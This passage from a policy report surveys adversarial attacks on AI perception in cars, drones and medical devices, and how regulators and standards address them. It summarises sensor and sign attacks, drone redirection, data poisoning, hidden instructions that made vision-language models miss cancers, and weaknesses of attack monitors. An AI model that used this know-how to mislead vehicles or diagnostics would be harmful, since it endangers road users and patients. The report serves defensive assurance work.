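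Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built a detector for specific attacks on simulated cars. It checks whether three cameras with overlapping views agree with each other and with the previous frame. They trained it on three kinds of attack: blur, electromagnetic interference and false objects added to the image. On a route not used in training, it classified all 4,450 test cases correctly. Two general anomaly detectors labelled more than 99% of the ordinary cases as attacks.

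A perfect score on 4,450 cases is still weak evidence for a car. Only 1,780 of the cases were ordinary driving. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test mileage, zero false alarms in 1,780 cases is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 600. The simulated cameras deliver 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour, so there could be up to about 120 false alarms an hour. The test also used the same three kinds of attack as the training. Sahu and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the monitor.

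Their monitor only raises an alarm. They suggest that the car could then switch to a backup controller that parks it safely, but leave this to future work. The choice of response matters because most alarms will probably be false. If someone attacks a car once in 10,000 hours and its monitor gives one false alarm every 100 hours, there will be 100 false alarms for each real attack. A car that stopped at every alarm would cause more disruption than the attacks, and attackers could stop it just by setting off the alarm. A hospital can use a milder response, such as asking a clinician to read the original scan.

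### Rules around the network

A safety shield is a simple rule or controller that checks each action the network chooses and replaces the dangerous ones. The route rules that defeated steering attacks in simulation worked this way, though they were not built for security. According to Schott and colleagues, shields suit dangers that engineers can easily measure and for which they can specify a safe response in advance.

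Suppose a car travels at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes with deceleration b. It needs

vt + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 10 meters per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 meters per second squared, that comes to 15 meters. A shield can force the car to brake whenever the measured distance to an obstacle approaches this figure. Engineers can then prove that the car stops in time whatever the network does, and whichever attack misled it. The proof assumes that the distance measurement is right, that the brakes work and that nothing suddenly moves into the gap. This is the kind of claim an assurance case can use most easily, because it does not depend on a list of known attacks.

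Such rules are hard to keep simple. Ferreira and colleagues discuss an emergency brake that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can measure distance, but it cannot tell the two apart well enough, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. Telling them apart requires a camera and a neural network, so the rule then depends on the same kind of perception whose errors it was meant to guard against.

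Sahu and colleagues saw both the benefit and the drawback of a safety controller when they tested two driving agents. The attacks generally did less harm to Interfuser, which has a safety controller, than to Transfuser. When the cameras were blurred about twice a second, Interfuser's driving score was 70 out of 100 and Transfuser's was 36. Under continuous blur, though, both scored below 2. Interfuser was also so cautious that, even with no attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route. The agents differ in other ways too, and the scores come from a single route. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the attack tests, better than with no attack, so small differences in these scores mean little.

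### How much error can a controller tolerate?

If the car above needs 15 meters to stop but starts braking when the measured distance is 20, it can tolerate a reading up to 5 meters too long. A perception contract makes this kind of allowance precise. For each true state of the world, it specifies the set of outputs that the perception model may give. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, list two conditions:

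- Conformance: in every environment the contract covers, the model's output stays within the permitted set.
- Correctness: as long as it does, the controller keeps the vehicle in a safe set of states.

Engineers can prove correctness with standard control theory, and the proof holds even if an attacker causes the error. Conformance is the weaker part of the argument because engineers can only check it on recorded or simulated data.

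Miao and colleagues also used the idea while the car was driving. Their software estimates which true states could have produced a camera reading and acts on the riskiest one, much as the pessimistic agents above do. They tested it on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had led to unsafe driving. The correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) and lengthened the corrected trips by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 to estimated states that did not fully conform.

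The scenarios varied the weather and the road but included no attacker. For the contract to cover an attacker, its list of environments would have to include every scene an attacker could create, and no dataset can show that it does. A contract is still useful for security because it states what an attacker has to achieve. Testers only have to ask whether anyone can make a distance reading more than 5 meters too long, rather than whether anyone can fool the camera. However, like the limits discussed earlier, a contract about collisions does not prevent a van from driving to the wrong address without crashing.

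### Testing by people who know the defense

An attacker who knows how a defence works can look for ways around it, so testing only with attackers who know nothing about it can overstate how well it works. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), researchers trained an opponent to exploit the weaknesses of a player in a simulated physical contest. The opponent won 87% of the time. Retraining the player against it cut that to about 10%, which looked like a successful defence. But new opponents trained against the retrained player won at least as often as the first one had. One version of the retrained player had also lost its ability to play against a normal opponent.

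Schott and colleagues give another example, defensive distillation, in which a smaller network learns to copy the graded outputs of a larger one. Its inventors proposed it as a universal defence, but later attacks defeated it. The drone-tracking detector described earlier also failed against attacks designed with it in mind.

The strength of the test matters too, because a manufacturer that tests only with a weak attack can badly underestimate the error a stronger one would cause. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three models that predict a car's path on live data from a test vehicle, without letting the models steer it. The attacks altered the numbers describing the car, the lane and nearby traffic. With no attack, all three models predicted the path to within 8 centimeters. A quick, simple attack increased the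 error in the final position by about 2 to 3 meters. A more thorough attack with the same limit on the size of the changes often increased it by more than 5 meters, and in the worst case by nearly 8.

For an assurance case, evaluators therefore need full knowledge of the defense and enough time to develop attacks against the finished version. Venkatesh and colleagues did this on a small scale by fixing each defended agent and then training new attackers against it, including some that could see which true states the agent still considered possible. All the attackers had to stay within ε.

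## What must makers of self-driving cars show today?

In Europe, Japan and other places that apply UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must show an approval authority that it has assessed and reduced a vehicle's cybersecurity risks. A newer UN regulation will also require an assurance case, which regulators call a safety case, for cars that drive themselves. The United States has no comparable federal rule. Regulation 155 doesn't mention AI or adversarial inputs, so whether a manufacturer must produce evidence about altered road signs depends on how the manufacturer and the authority interpret the regulation's broad duties.

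### What Regulation 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, requires two checks. An approval authority first examines the manufacturer's procedures for managing cybersecurity, from development until the last vehicle of a type leaves the road, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It then examines each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protections. The authority reviews the documents and tests some of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on those against risks the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer rates altered road signs as a low risk, the authority may never test the protections against them.

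An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Most involve servers, wireless links, software updates and data ports. The list also includes false satellite-navigation messages, interference with sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. These entries fit attacks on the sensor itself fairly well, but they fit a sticker on a stop sign less well because the camera records the sticker accurately.

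The countermeasures in the annex fit even worse. For sensor interference, it prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, and for sensor manipulation, measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access. Neither would stop someone from altering a sign. The annex also includes a more useful suggestion, that comparing data from different sources could counter manipulated sensor data, but lists it under a different threat, the evasion of monitoring systems.

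### Does a general duty cover a specific attack?

The researchers and engineers at the 2024 seminar described earlier found no clear method in these documents for including security risks in a safety assessment. In October 2026 the Netherlands gave UN experts a presentation subtitled "Bridging the Gap Between AI and Current Open Norms". According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the Dutch proposal would require companies to manage AI through organizational procedures for data, model development, validation, changes and monitoring. The proposal is meant to avoid AI tests for individual products, so adopting it would not by itself require anyone to test how a car responds to an altered sign.

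Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider the listed threats and "any other relevant risk". That arguably includes attacks on traffic-sign recognition, which researchers have been publishing for years. If a listed countermeasure is not enough, the manufacturer must find another. It must also keep checking whether its protections work against new threats and report to the authority at least once a year, so its evidence is less likely to go out of date.

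The reply is open to challenge because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign is not such a threat.

The reply is fairly convincing that a duty exists, but the critics are right that, even on the broader reading, nobody has specified what evidence is enough. One company could dismiss altered signs in a paragraph while another spent a year testing them, and both could say they had considered the risk. Naming these attacks in the annex would be a modest change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a similar earlier amendment, which improved the explanations and examples for spoofing threats.

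### A new rule built around the safety case

On June 24, 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first international regulation for such systems. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, also suits countries that don't require this approval, such as the United States.

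Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties in the draft technical regulation. The manufacturer must run a safety management system with internal and independent audits, and define the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as road types, speeds and weather. It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then assemble a safety case showing that no unreasonable risk remains. Once the cars are in use, it must monitor them and report safety problems. Authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests.

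The draft sets no numerical thresholds. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A maker could therefore include an argument about attacks, but could also leave it out.

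The comparison with human drivers may be the best argument for including attacks in what makers must show. According to draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, the system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would still stop at a stop sign with a few odd stickers on it, so a car that drove through would fall short of the standard in that situation. A manufacturer could answer that the standard concerns overall safety, and that a rare attack hardly changes the average.

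The draft guidance on reporting security problems is narrower. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make companies report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the small computers in a car. The proposal also deletes an entry on manipulation of the driving system's control channel. A misleading object beside the road does not threaten a control unit in the usual sense, so a company might not report it under this heading, though it would probably have to report a resulting crash as a safety event.

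Monitoring could also miss an attack that redirects a vehicle. In October the European Commission presented possible safety indicators, tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But the delivery van in the earlier example would keep a normal distance from the vehicle ahead while driving to the attacker's address.

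The rules are still developing. The United Kingdom has pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. UNECE's forum is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027. A group that first meets in The Hague on December 7 has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The group's topics include end-to-end AI, because Japan and others worry that nobody can see how such a network reached a decision or reliably reproduce that decision after an accident. The summary of the topics does not mention attacks.

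### The United States, Britain and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no government body approves a car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, can force a recall if it finds a safety defect, so the main federal check comes after the cars are on the road. Sidley explains that federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not, and thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

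Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA's agenda that month included an advance notice on assessing the performance of automated driving systems, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The agency uses an advance notice to seek opinions before it drafts a rule. *H. R. 7390* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February, would change NHTSA's authority over these vehicles. According to Sidley, the bill is meant to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

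NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 31, 2027. The agency has listed about fifteen possible chapters, including safety cases, testing methods, work zones and crashworthiness. None has cybersecurity or deliberate interference in its title, though the chapters on safety cases and testing could cover both.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorization before a car may legally drive itself, and the car must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The detailed scheme has been in development since then. Britain also uses Regulation 155. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation's requirements closely match the ISO/SAE 21434 standard.

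China's representative told UN experts in January 2026 that the country's own regulation builds on the draft UN text and adds more detailed provisions. These could make it easier to check whether a manufacturer has tested for attacks, but only if some of them cover such attacks.

### Standards that companies may choose to follow

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they still shape what approval authorities expect. Regulation 155 cites ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of what an authority's examiners should know.

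The newest specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers poor performance without a fault. It prescribes a cycle of requirements, data checks, testing and monitoring that leads to an assurance argument, which the company must re-evaluate periodically. It sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because AI uses vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Its scope covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors but does not list deliberate attacks, and no clause heading mentions security.

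UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. It lists many topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but leaves most of the detail on security to other standards.

| Standard | Main evidence | Where an adversarial input could enter |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analysis and tests of faults | Nowhere obvious, since nothing is broken |
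| ISO 21448 | Situations that cause errors, and tests of them | As one of those situations |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat analysis and security tests | As a threat, if the analysis includes the scene outside the car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Assurance argument for the AI component | As a robustness requirement |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for the whole product | As a hazard, with help from a security standard |

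Adversarial inputs could fall within the work of four of the five teams, and each of those four could assume that another is handling them.

### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on these roads". Engineers split the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method called AMLAS that does this for a machine-learning component in six stages:

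1. Define the component's role in the vehicle and the conditions of use.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements that a model can meet.
3. Justify the data used for training and testing.
4. Justify how the developers trained and selected the model.
5. Verify the model on data it has not encountered before.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements once installed in the vehicle.

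At each stage the engineers also write down their assumptions, because the argument is valid only as long as those assumptions remain true. If they find a problem at a late stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. AMLAS is mainly for models, such as object detectors, that are trained on labeled examples, so it does not directly fit a policy trained by trial and error.

Richard Hawkins (2025) wrote a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, titled *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera-based road-sign detector. The safety claim in the example is, in effect, that the car detects stop signs in time.

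Engineers first analyze the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 to set how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. They use that limit and the number of signs on the route to work out an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera captures each sign in many frames, they also decide how many detections the car needs, and at what distance, to brake comfortably on a bad road. The result is a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 meters. Other requirements limit false detections and rule out errors of more than 1.2 meters in a sign's position.

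The engineers then translate these into a score developers can use, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must reach this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with signs that are partly hidden or damaged.

The data came from about 52,000 photographs of 43 types of sign on German roads. The car was meant for Britain, so the team removed signs that do not exist there. Too few photographs showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic images. They trained many candidate models and picked the one with the best balance between missed and false signs.

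People who had not developed the model then assembled the verification data, including combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A tool called DeepCert, which combines testing with formal proof, showed that the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. An assessor can trace that result back to the limit on missed signs.

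### Where an attack would have to be argued

The example covers only errors from the model's own shortcomings. It leaves hardware and software faults to other work and contains no argument about deliberate attacks. That is a reasonable limit for a teaching example, but a manufacturer that used it as a template would also leave out attacks. The table shows what else each step would need.

| Step | In the example | Needed for an attacker |
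|---|---|---|
| Vehicle analysis | Permitted misses per 1,000 miles | Harm if someone chooses which sign the car misses |
| Detector requirement | Detection in 95% of frames | A limit on misses of the same sign |
| Conditions | Weather, light, hidden or damaged signs | Signs that someone has altered on purpose |
| Verification | Tests and proofs for haze | Attacks by testers who know the detector |
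| Installed system | Outside the example | Evidence that maps or other sensors catch the error |

The second row matters because a car can meet the 95% requirement without ever detecting a particular stop sign. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs and records 100 frames of each. It can miss 100 of the 2,000 frames and still meet the requirement. If the misses are spread evenly, it misses five frames of each sign and has plenty of chances to stop. If all 100 belong to one sign, it never detects that sign. Glare could occasionally bunch the misses this way, and an attacker would do it on purpose. The limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles would expose the problem only if the tests included such a sign.

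Good results on damaged signs are only weak evidence of how a system will handle signs altered by an attacker. Both kinds of sign have marks that do not belong there, but in the experiments described earlier, random patterns usually had much less effect than adversarial ones. The haze result is limited in a similar way, because it covers one kind of change to the image and an attacker can choose another.

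Manufacturers also cannot remove the risk of altered signs by restricting the conditions in which the car operates. Hawkins notes that if the detector fails in thick fog, engineers can agree that the system will operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car can measure visibility and hand over control or stop. It has no comparable way to tell that someone has altered a sign on the street ahead, so it has to tolerate the false reading or detect it some other way.

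A safety case could address adversarial manipulation by claiming that no alteration that leaves a stop sign readable to a careful driver makes the car pass it without stopping. It would have to state what the attacker knows and which kinds of alteration the testers tried, and explain why map data or a second sensor would not fail at the same time. Wang and colleagues' rooftop tests on four commercial cars are close to the evidence required, though a manufacturer would want more runs, normal speeds and testers with full access to the software.

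### What developers publish

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. One of its five main claims is that the vehicle remains acceptably safe despite reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Evidence about altered signs or false sensor signals would fit naturally under this claim. Waymo published a paper on its approach to safety cases in 2023.

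Both documents explain how the company organizes its argument, but neither contains the full test evidence, so an outsider cannot use them to check how either company's vehicles respond to a particular sensor attack. Approval authorities will see more of this evidence under Regulation 185. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer can retain the additional material it makes available for inspection, and authorities must treat its trade secrets as confidential. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed list of a car's weaknesses would help an attacker. But it also means the public depends on the authority's examiners to ask whether anyone tested the car against such attacks.

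## What must makers of drones and medical devices show today?

Makers of small drones have to show very little about attacks on perception, because neither Europe nor the United States certifies most of these aircraft. Medical device makers must give US regulators cybersecurity evidence before selling a connected device, and draft US guidance covers attacks that evade a model. The European Union's AI Act will require protection against adversarial examples, but not until August 2028 for medical devices, and this requirement does not apply directly to drones, aircraft or cars.

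### Drones that nobody certifies

European rules sort drone flights into three categories. In the "open" category, anyone may fly a drone of less than 25 kg within sight and no higher than 120 meters without asking an authority first. The manufacturer must meet product rules and put a class label on the drone. In the "specific" category, which covers riskier flights, the operator usually needs an authorization based on a risk assessment, and at the higher risk levels the authority also examines the design. In the "certified" category, which covers drones that carry people or dangerous goods or that are large and fly over crowds, the drone needs full certification, as a crewed aircraft does.

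The follow modes described earlier are mostly found on open-category drones. Product rules for the lightest classes require a drone in follow mode to stay within 50 meters of its pilot, who must be able to take back control. The distance limit does not protect against the patterned umbrella, which made drones come too close.

The United States also lets people fly drones under 55 pounds for business without an airworthiness certificate, as long as the drones stay within sight. A proposed rule called Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that manufacturers would obtain an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of traditional certification by showing that they meet industry standards approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The draft final rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations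 in July 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still under review on December 3.

Part 108 would add cybersecurity duties for manufacturers, which Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* describes as protecting a drone's equipment, systems and networks. The proposal targets "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", a standard term in aviation security. European guidance on aircraft security, AMC 20-42, defines the term to include malware and forged data but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. That definition would cover false data sent over a radio link but not a printed sign or an umbrella.

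### What EASA asks about attacks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses adversarial inputs more directly than any other aviation regulator discussed here. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper published in March 2024, is not yet binding. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Under the guidance, a manufacturer would identify the security risks that machine learning adds, document how it reduces them, and verify that its protections work.

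EASA names three kinds of attack that a manufacturer could consider. In an evasion attack, the attacker finds small changes to the inputs that cause large changes in the outputs, such as wrong decisions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data to change the algorithm's behavior "in a chosen direction". In an oracle attack, the attacker sends inputs to a model and studies the outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack.

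The guidance's wording leaves two gaps. Evasion covers small changes, but the umbrella and signs that misled drones were large and easy to see. The guidance mentions a direction chosen by the attacker only under poisoning, although the drone experiments achieved this by changing only what the camera saw. A careful manufacturer could read the guidance broadly enough to cover both, but a less careful one could argue that neither belongs in its assessment because the paper builds on AMC 20-42, whose definition excludes physical attacks.

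EASA acknowledges in its concept paper that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases, and that protection may weaken faster than it does for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore calls for systems that fail "safely and securely" when someone attacks them in an unforeseen way. This aim is sensible, but a drone with manipulated camera input may be unable to find a safe place to land.

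According to the paper, manufacturers should also check that backup components have uncorrelated errors. At least when nobody is attacking the system, this check guards against the mistake described earlier for cameras and lidar, where failure probabilities are multiplied as if the failures were independent.

### An average error and a chosen one

Part of EASA's safety method estimates how a model will perform on new inputs. The calculation starts from the error on the data used in development, E_in, and adds a margin for the difference between that data and new data, called the generalization gap:

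E_out ≤ E_in + gap.

Suppose a landing-site detector is wrong on 1% of its development images, and the engineers can show that its error rate on new images will be at most 0.5 percentage points higher. They can then expect it to be wrong on at most 1.5% of new images. EASA notes that such errors are averages. The bound also assumes that the new images come from the same range of conditions as the development images, in the same proportions. An attacker can look for images that the detector gets wrong, or create ones that the development data never represented.

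EASA says a system should monitor its inputs for data from outside the conditions it was designed for, and keep the aircraft safe when such data appears. EASA concedes that detecting such data is much harder for images than for simple measurements. It is harder still if an attacker designs the image to look normal to the monitor.

### Why the first rules stop at medium risk

Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A to E, according to how bad its failure could be. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones and C for major ones. EASA will at first accept machine learning in onboard equipment only at levels C to E.

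For large airplanes, regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a major one no more than about once in 100,000. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test mileage, showing this by flying alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours for the first limit and 300,000 for the second. Engineers normally avoid this much testing by tracing each line of software back to a requirement, but they can't do this with the weights of a neural network.

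The ceiling is less restrictive for drones than it sounds. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, suggests that level D may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. A learned flight controller could therefore be acceptable on a small drone at an assurance level too low for an airliner. The reasoning is that a small drone usually does limited harm when it crashes. This reasoning fits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker can choose whom the drone hits.

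### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA has no general rule for machine learning on aircraft. Its existing regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, and the agency expects them to be adequate for models that no longer change after training. For each project, the agency and the company use an "issue paper" to agree on the evidence needed. The agency wants to start with low-risk uses, and it treats systems that continue to learn in flight as a research topic.

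The roadmap does not mention adversarial inputs. But its research program includes a review of "aberrant" behavior in learned systems, and the FAA's existing security policies still apply to certified aircraft, so the FAA could ask about attacks in a project's issue paper. Each issue paper is specific to one applicant, so it is hard for anyone else to know whether the FAA asks.

According to the roadmap, the FAA and NASA are studying safety arguments built on three properties. Intent means that the engineers have described the right behavior, correctness means that the system behaves as described in foreseeable conditions, and innocuity means that anything else the system can do is harmless. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. This approach could help with redirection because an argument for innocuity would have to cover behavior the engineers did not describe, including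 behavior an attacker might bring out.

It would not cover everything. A drone that flies toward a shrinking box is doing what its designers described. The umbrella attack is therefore a failure of correctness only if a deceptive umbrella counts as a foreseeable condition. The FAA could settle this by including deliberate interference in the conditions that applicants must consider.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published two years after the roadmap, reports on research that ended in September 2024. It found great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

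### Reinforcement learning has to wait

The FAA and EASA both look to a joint standard from two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. A presentation on the standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), described its seventh draft. The first edition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models trained on labeled examples and then frozen, and only up to level C. It excludes information security and policies trained by trial and error.

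The draft treats a deployed model like ordinary software, as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This works well for a frozen model in a stable environment, but not for evidence about attacks, because a new attack method can make that evidence outdated.

The committee had about 1,800 comments to address after its first ballot and missed its target of publishing in June 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31. Two separate reports, neither of them a standard, are also planned. The one on information security has the same target date, and the one on reinforcement learning, which will identify what the main document lacks, is due by June 30, 2027.

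European regulators are slightly ahead on this point. On June 3, 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and explores "advanced automation", in which a person may be far away or not involved at all. Comments closed on August 12. The agency's earlier guidance covered only supervised and unsupervised learning, so it left out the systems attacked in much of the research on redirection.

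EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. Its proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

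Certified aircraft are already subject to security duties. EASA notes that the EU's basic aviation law requires a product's integrity, "including protection against information security threats", to hold for its operational life. Two further regulations, one applicable since October 2025 and the other since February 2026, require aviation organizations to manage information security risks, according to EASA's guidance. Like the cybersecurity regulation for cars, these duties are broad enough to include attacks on perception, but they don't require a particular test.

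### Weapons and adaptive opponents

Military drones follow separate rules. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, directly addresses deliberate deception. It requires testing to show that such weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

A test against an "adaptive" adversary has to let the opposing team study the weapon and change its methods, because a test against last year's decoys would show only how the weapon handles known tricks. An earlier section recommended similar testing by people who know the defense. The directive also requires testers to re-evaluate a system after changes, including changes that come from machine learning.

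The directive's definition of a failure includes loss of intended function caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures. It aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. An attack on a civilian vehicle by a drone that an enemy had redirected would fit that definition. The directive does not distinguish such an attack from one caused by a simple error, but it comes closest of the rules in this section to describing harm from redirection.

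The directive binds the department, so it applies to manufacturers through contracts rather than through a license to sell. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't set a required success rate for the tests, and the results are rarely public.

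### Medical devices in the United States

Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers to provide cybersecurity evidence for any "cyber device", roughly a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. They must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse an application that lacks this information.

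The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions, updated in June 2025, describes the evidence the agency expects from medical device manufacturers. They should model the threats to the device and everything connected to it, including how one attack could harm many patients. They should then test the protections, send the software malformed inputs (fuzz testing) and have specialists try to break in (penetration testing). The penetration testing report should cover how independent the specialists were and how long they worked.

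The guidance also explains how to rate security risks, which the road-vehicle standards leave unresolved. A manufacturer rates a risk by how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability, not by how often it has been exploited, because past data cannot predict what an attacker will do.

These duties address the likely attacks on medical devices better than the rules for cars address altered road signs. Someone who alters a CT scan on a hospital network, or glucose readings on a wireless link, has to interfere with data in transit or in storage. Encryption and checks on where data came from can prevent much of that, and penetration testers know how to look for weaknesses in both. These protections help less when the person submitting the image is entitled to do so, like the dishonest dermatologist described earlier.

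A second document, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, covers the model itself. Its examples of threats include "model evasion", poisoned data and stolen models. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their security testing addresses the risks to the model, and mentions fuzz testing and penetration testing.

Neither test is well suited to finding adversarial inputs. Fuzz testing looks for inputs that crash software or make it misbehave, but an adversarial scan is a valid file. Random changes also had much less effect than chosen ones in the experiments described earlier, so a device could pass fuzz testing and still be easy to mislead. Penetration testers could attack the model directly if the manufacturer asked them to, but the draft doesn't specify how strong the attack should be, how much the testers should know about the model, or what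 error rate would be acceptable.

FDA guidance is not binding, but companies usually follow it because otherwise they must convince reviewers some other way. Their duties also depend on what a product is for. A general-purpose chatbot does not become a medical device merely because a doctor shows it a scan, and an insurer's software for screening claims is not a medical device either. The vision-language models that missed cancers when an image contained hidden instructions were also general-purpose products.

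### Medical devices in Europe

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, information security, verification and validation. They must also set minimum security measures for the networks and hardware on which the software runs, including protection against unauthorized access. The regulation does not mention adversarial inputs.

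A manufacturer could hardly claim to follow the state of the art in 2026 while ignoring attacks that researchers have published since 2018, so the regulation arguably covers them already. Guidance from the EU's device coordination group lists security feature tests, fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing as possible methods, which leaves much the same gap as in the United States.

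Another clause is written with accidents in mind. If a programmable device has a "single fault", the manufacturer must remove or reduce the resulting risks as far as possible. An attack on perception may involve no fault, or it may corrupt several readings at once.

Most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment falls into a class that an independent body must assess before sale. That body can ask for more evidence on attacks if it thinks the manufacturer has neglected them. The classification also determines whether the AI Act's strictest requirements apply.

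### How far Article 15 reaches

The AI Act is a general EU law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, they must include measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion", meaning inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake".

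The first phrase covers redirection well, because someone who makes a diagnostic system report a chosen disease has altered its output, even if its average accuracy stays the same. The second is narrower, since a system that pursues the wrong goal competently may make no mistake at any single step. Manufacturers who read only the part about adversarial examples could therefore test for wrong answers without considering which wrong answer an attacker would want. The words "unauthorized third parties" also leave it unclear whether an authorized user who cheats is covered.

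*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The phrase "where appropriate" is one obvious difficulty, because the article does not define which measures are enough. The Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics they set in advance, but it does not prescribe an adversarial test.

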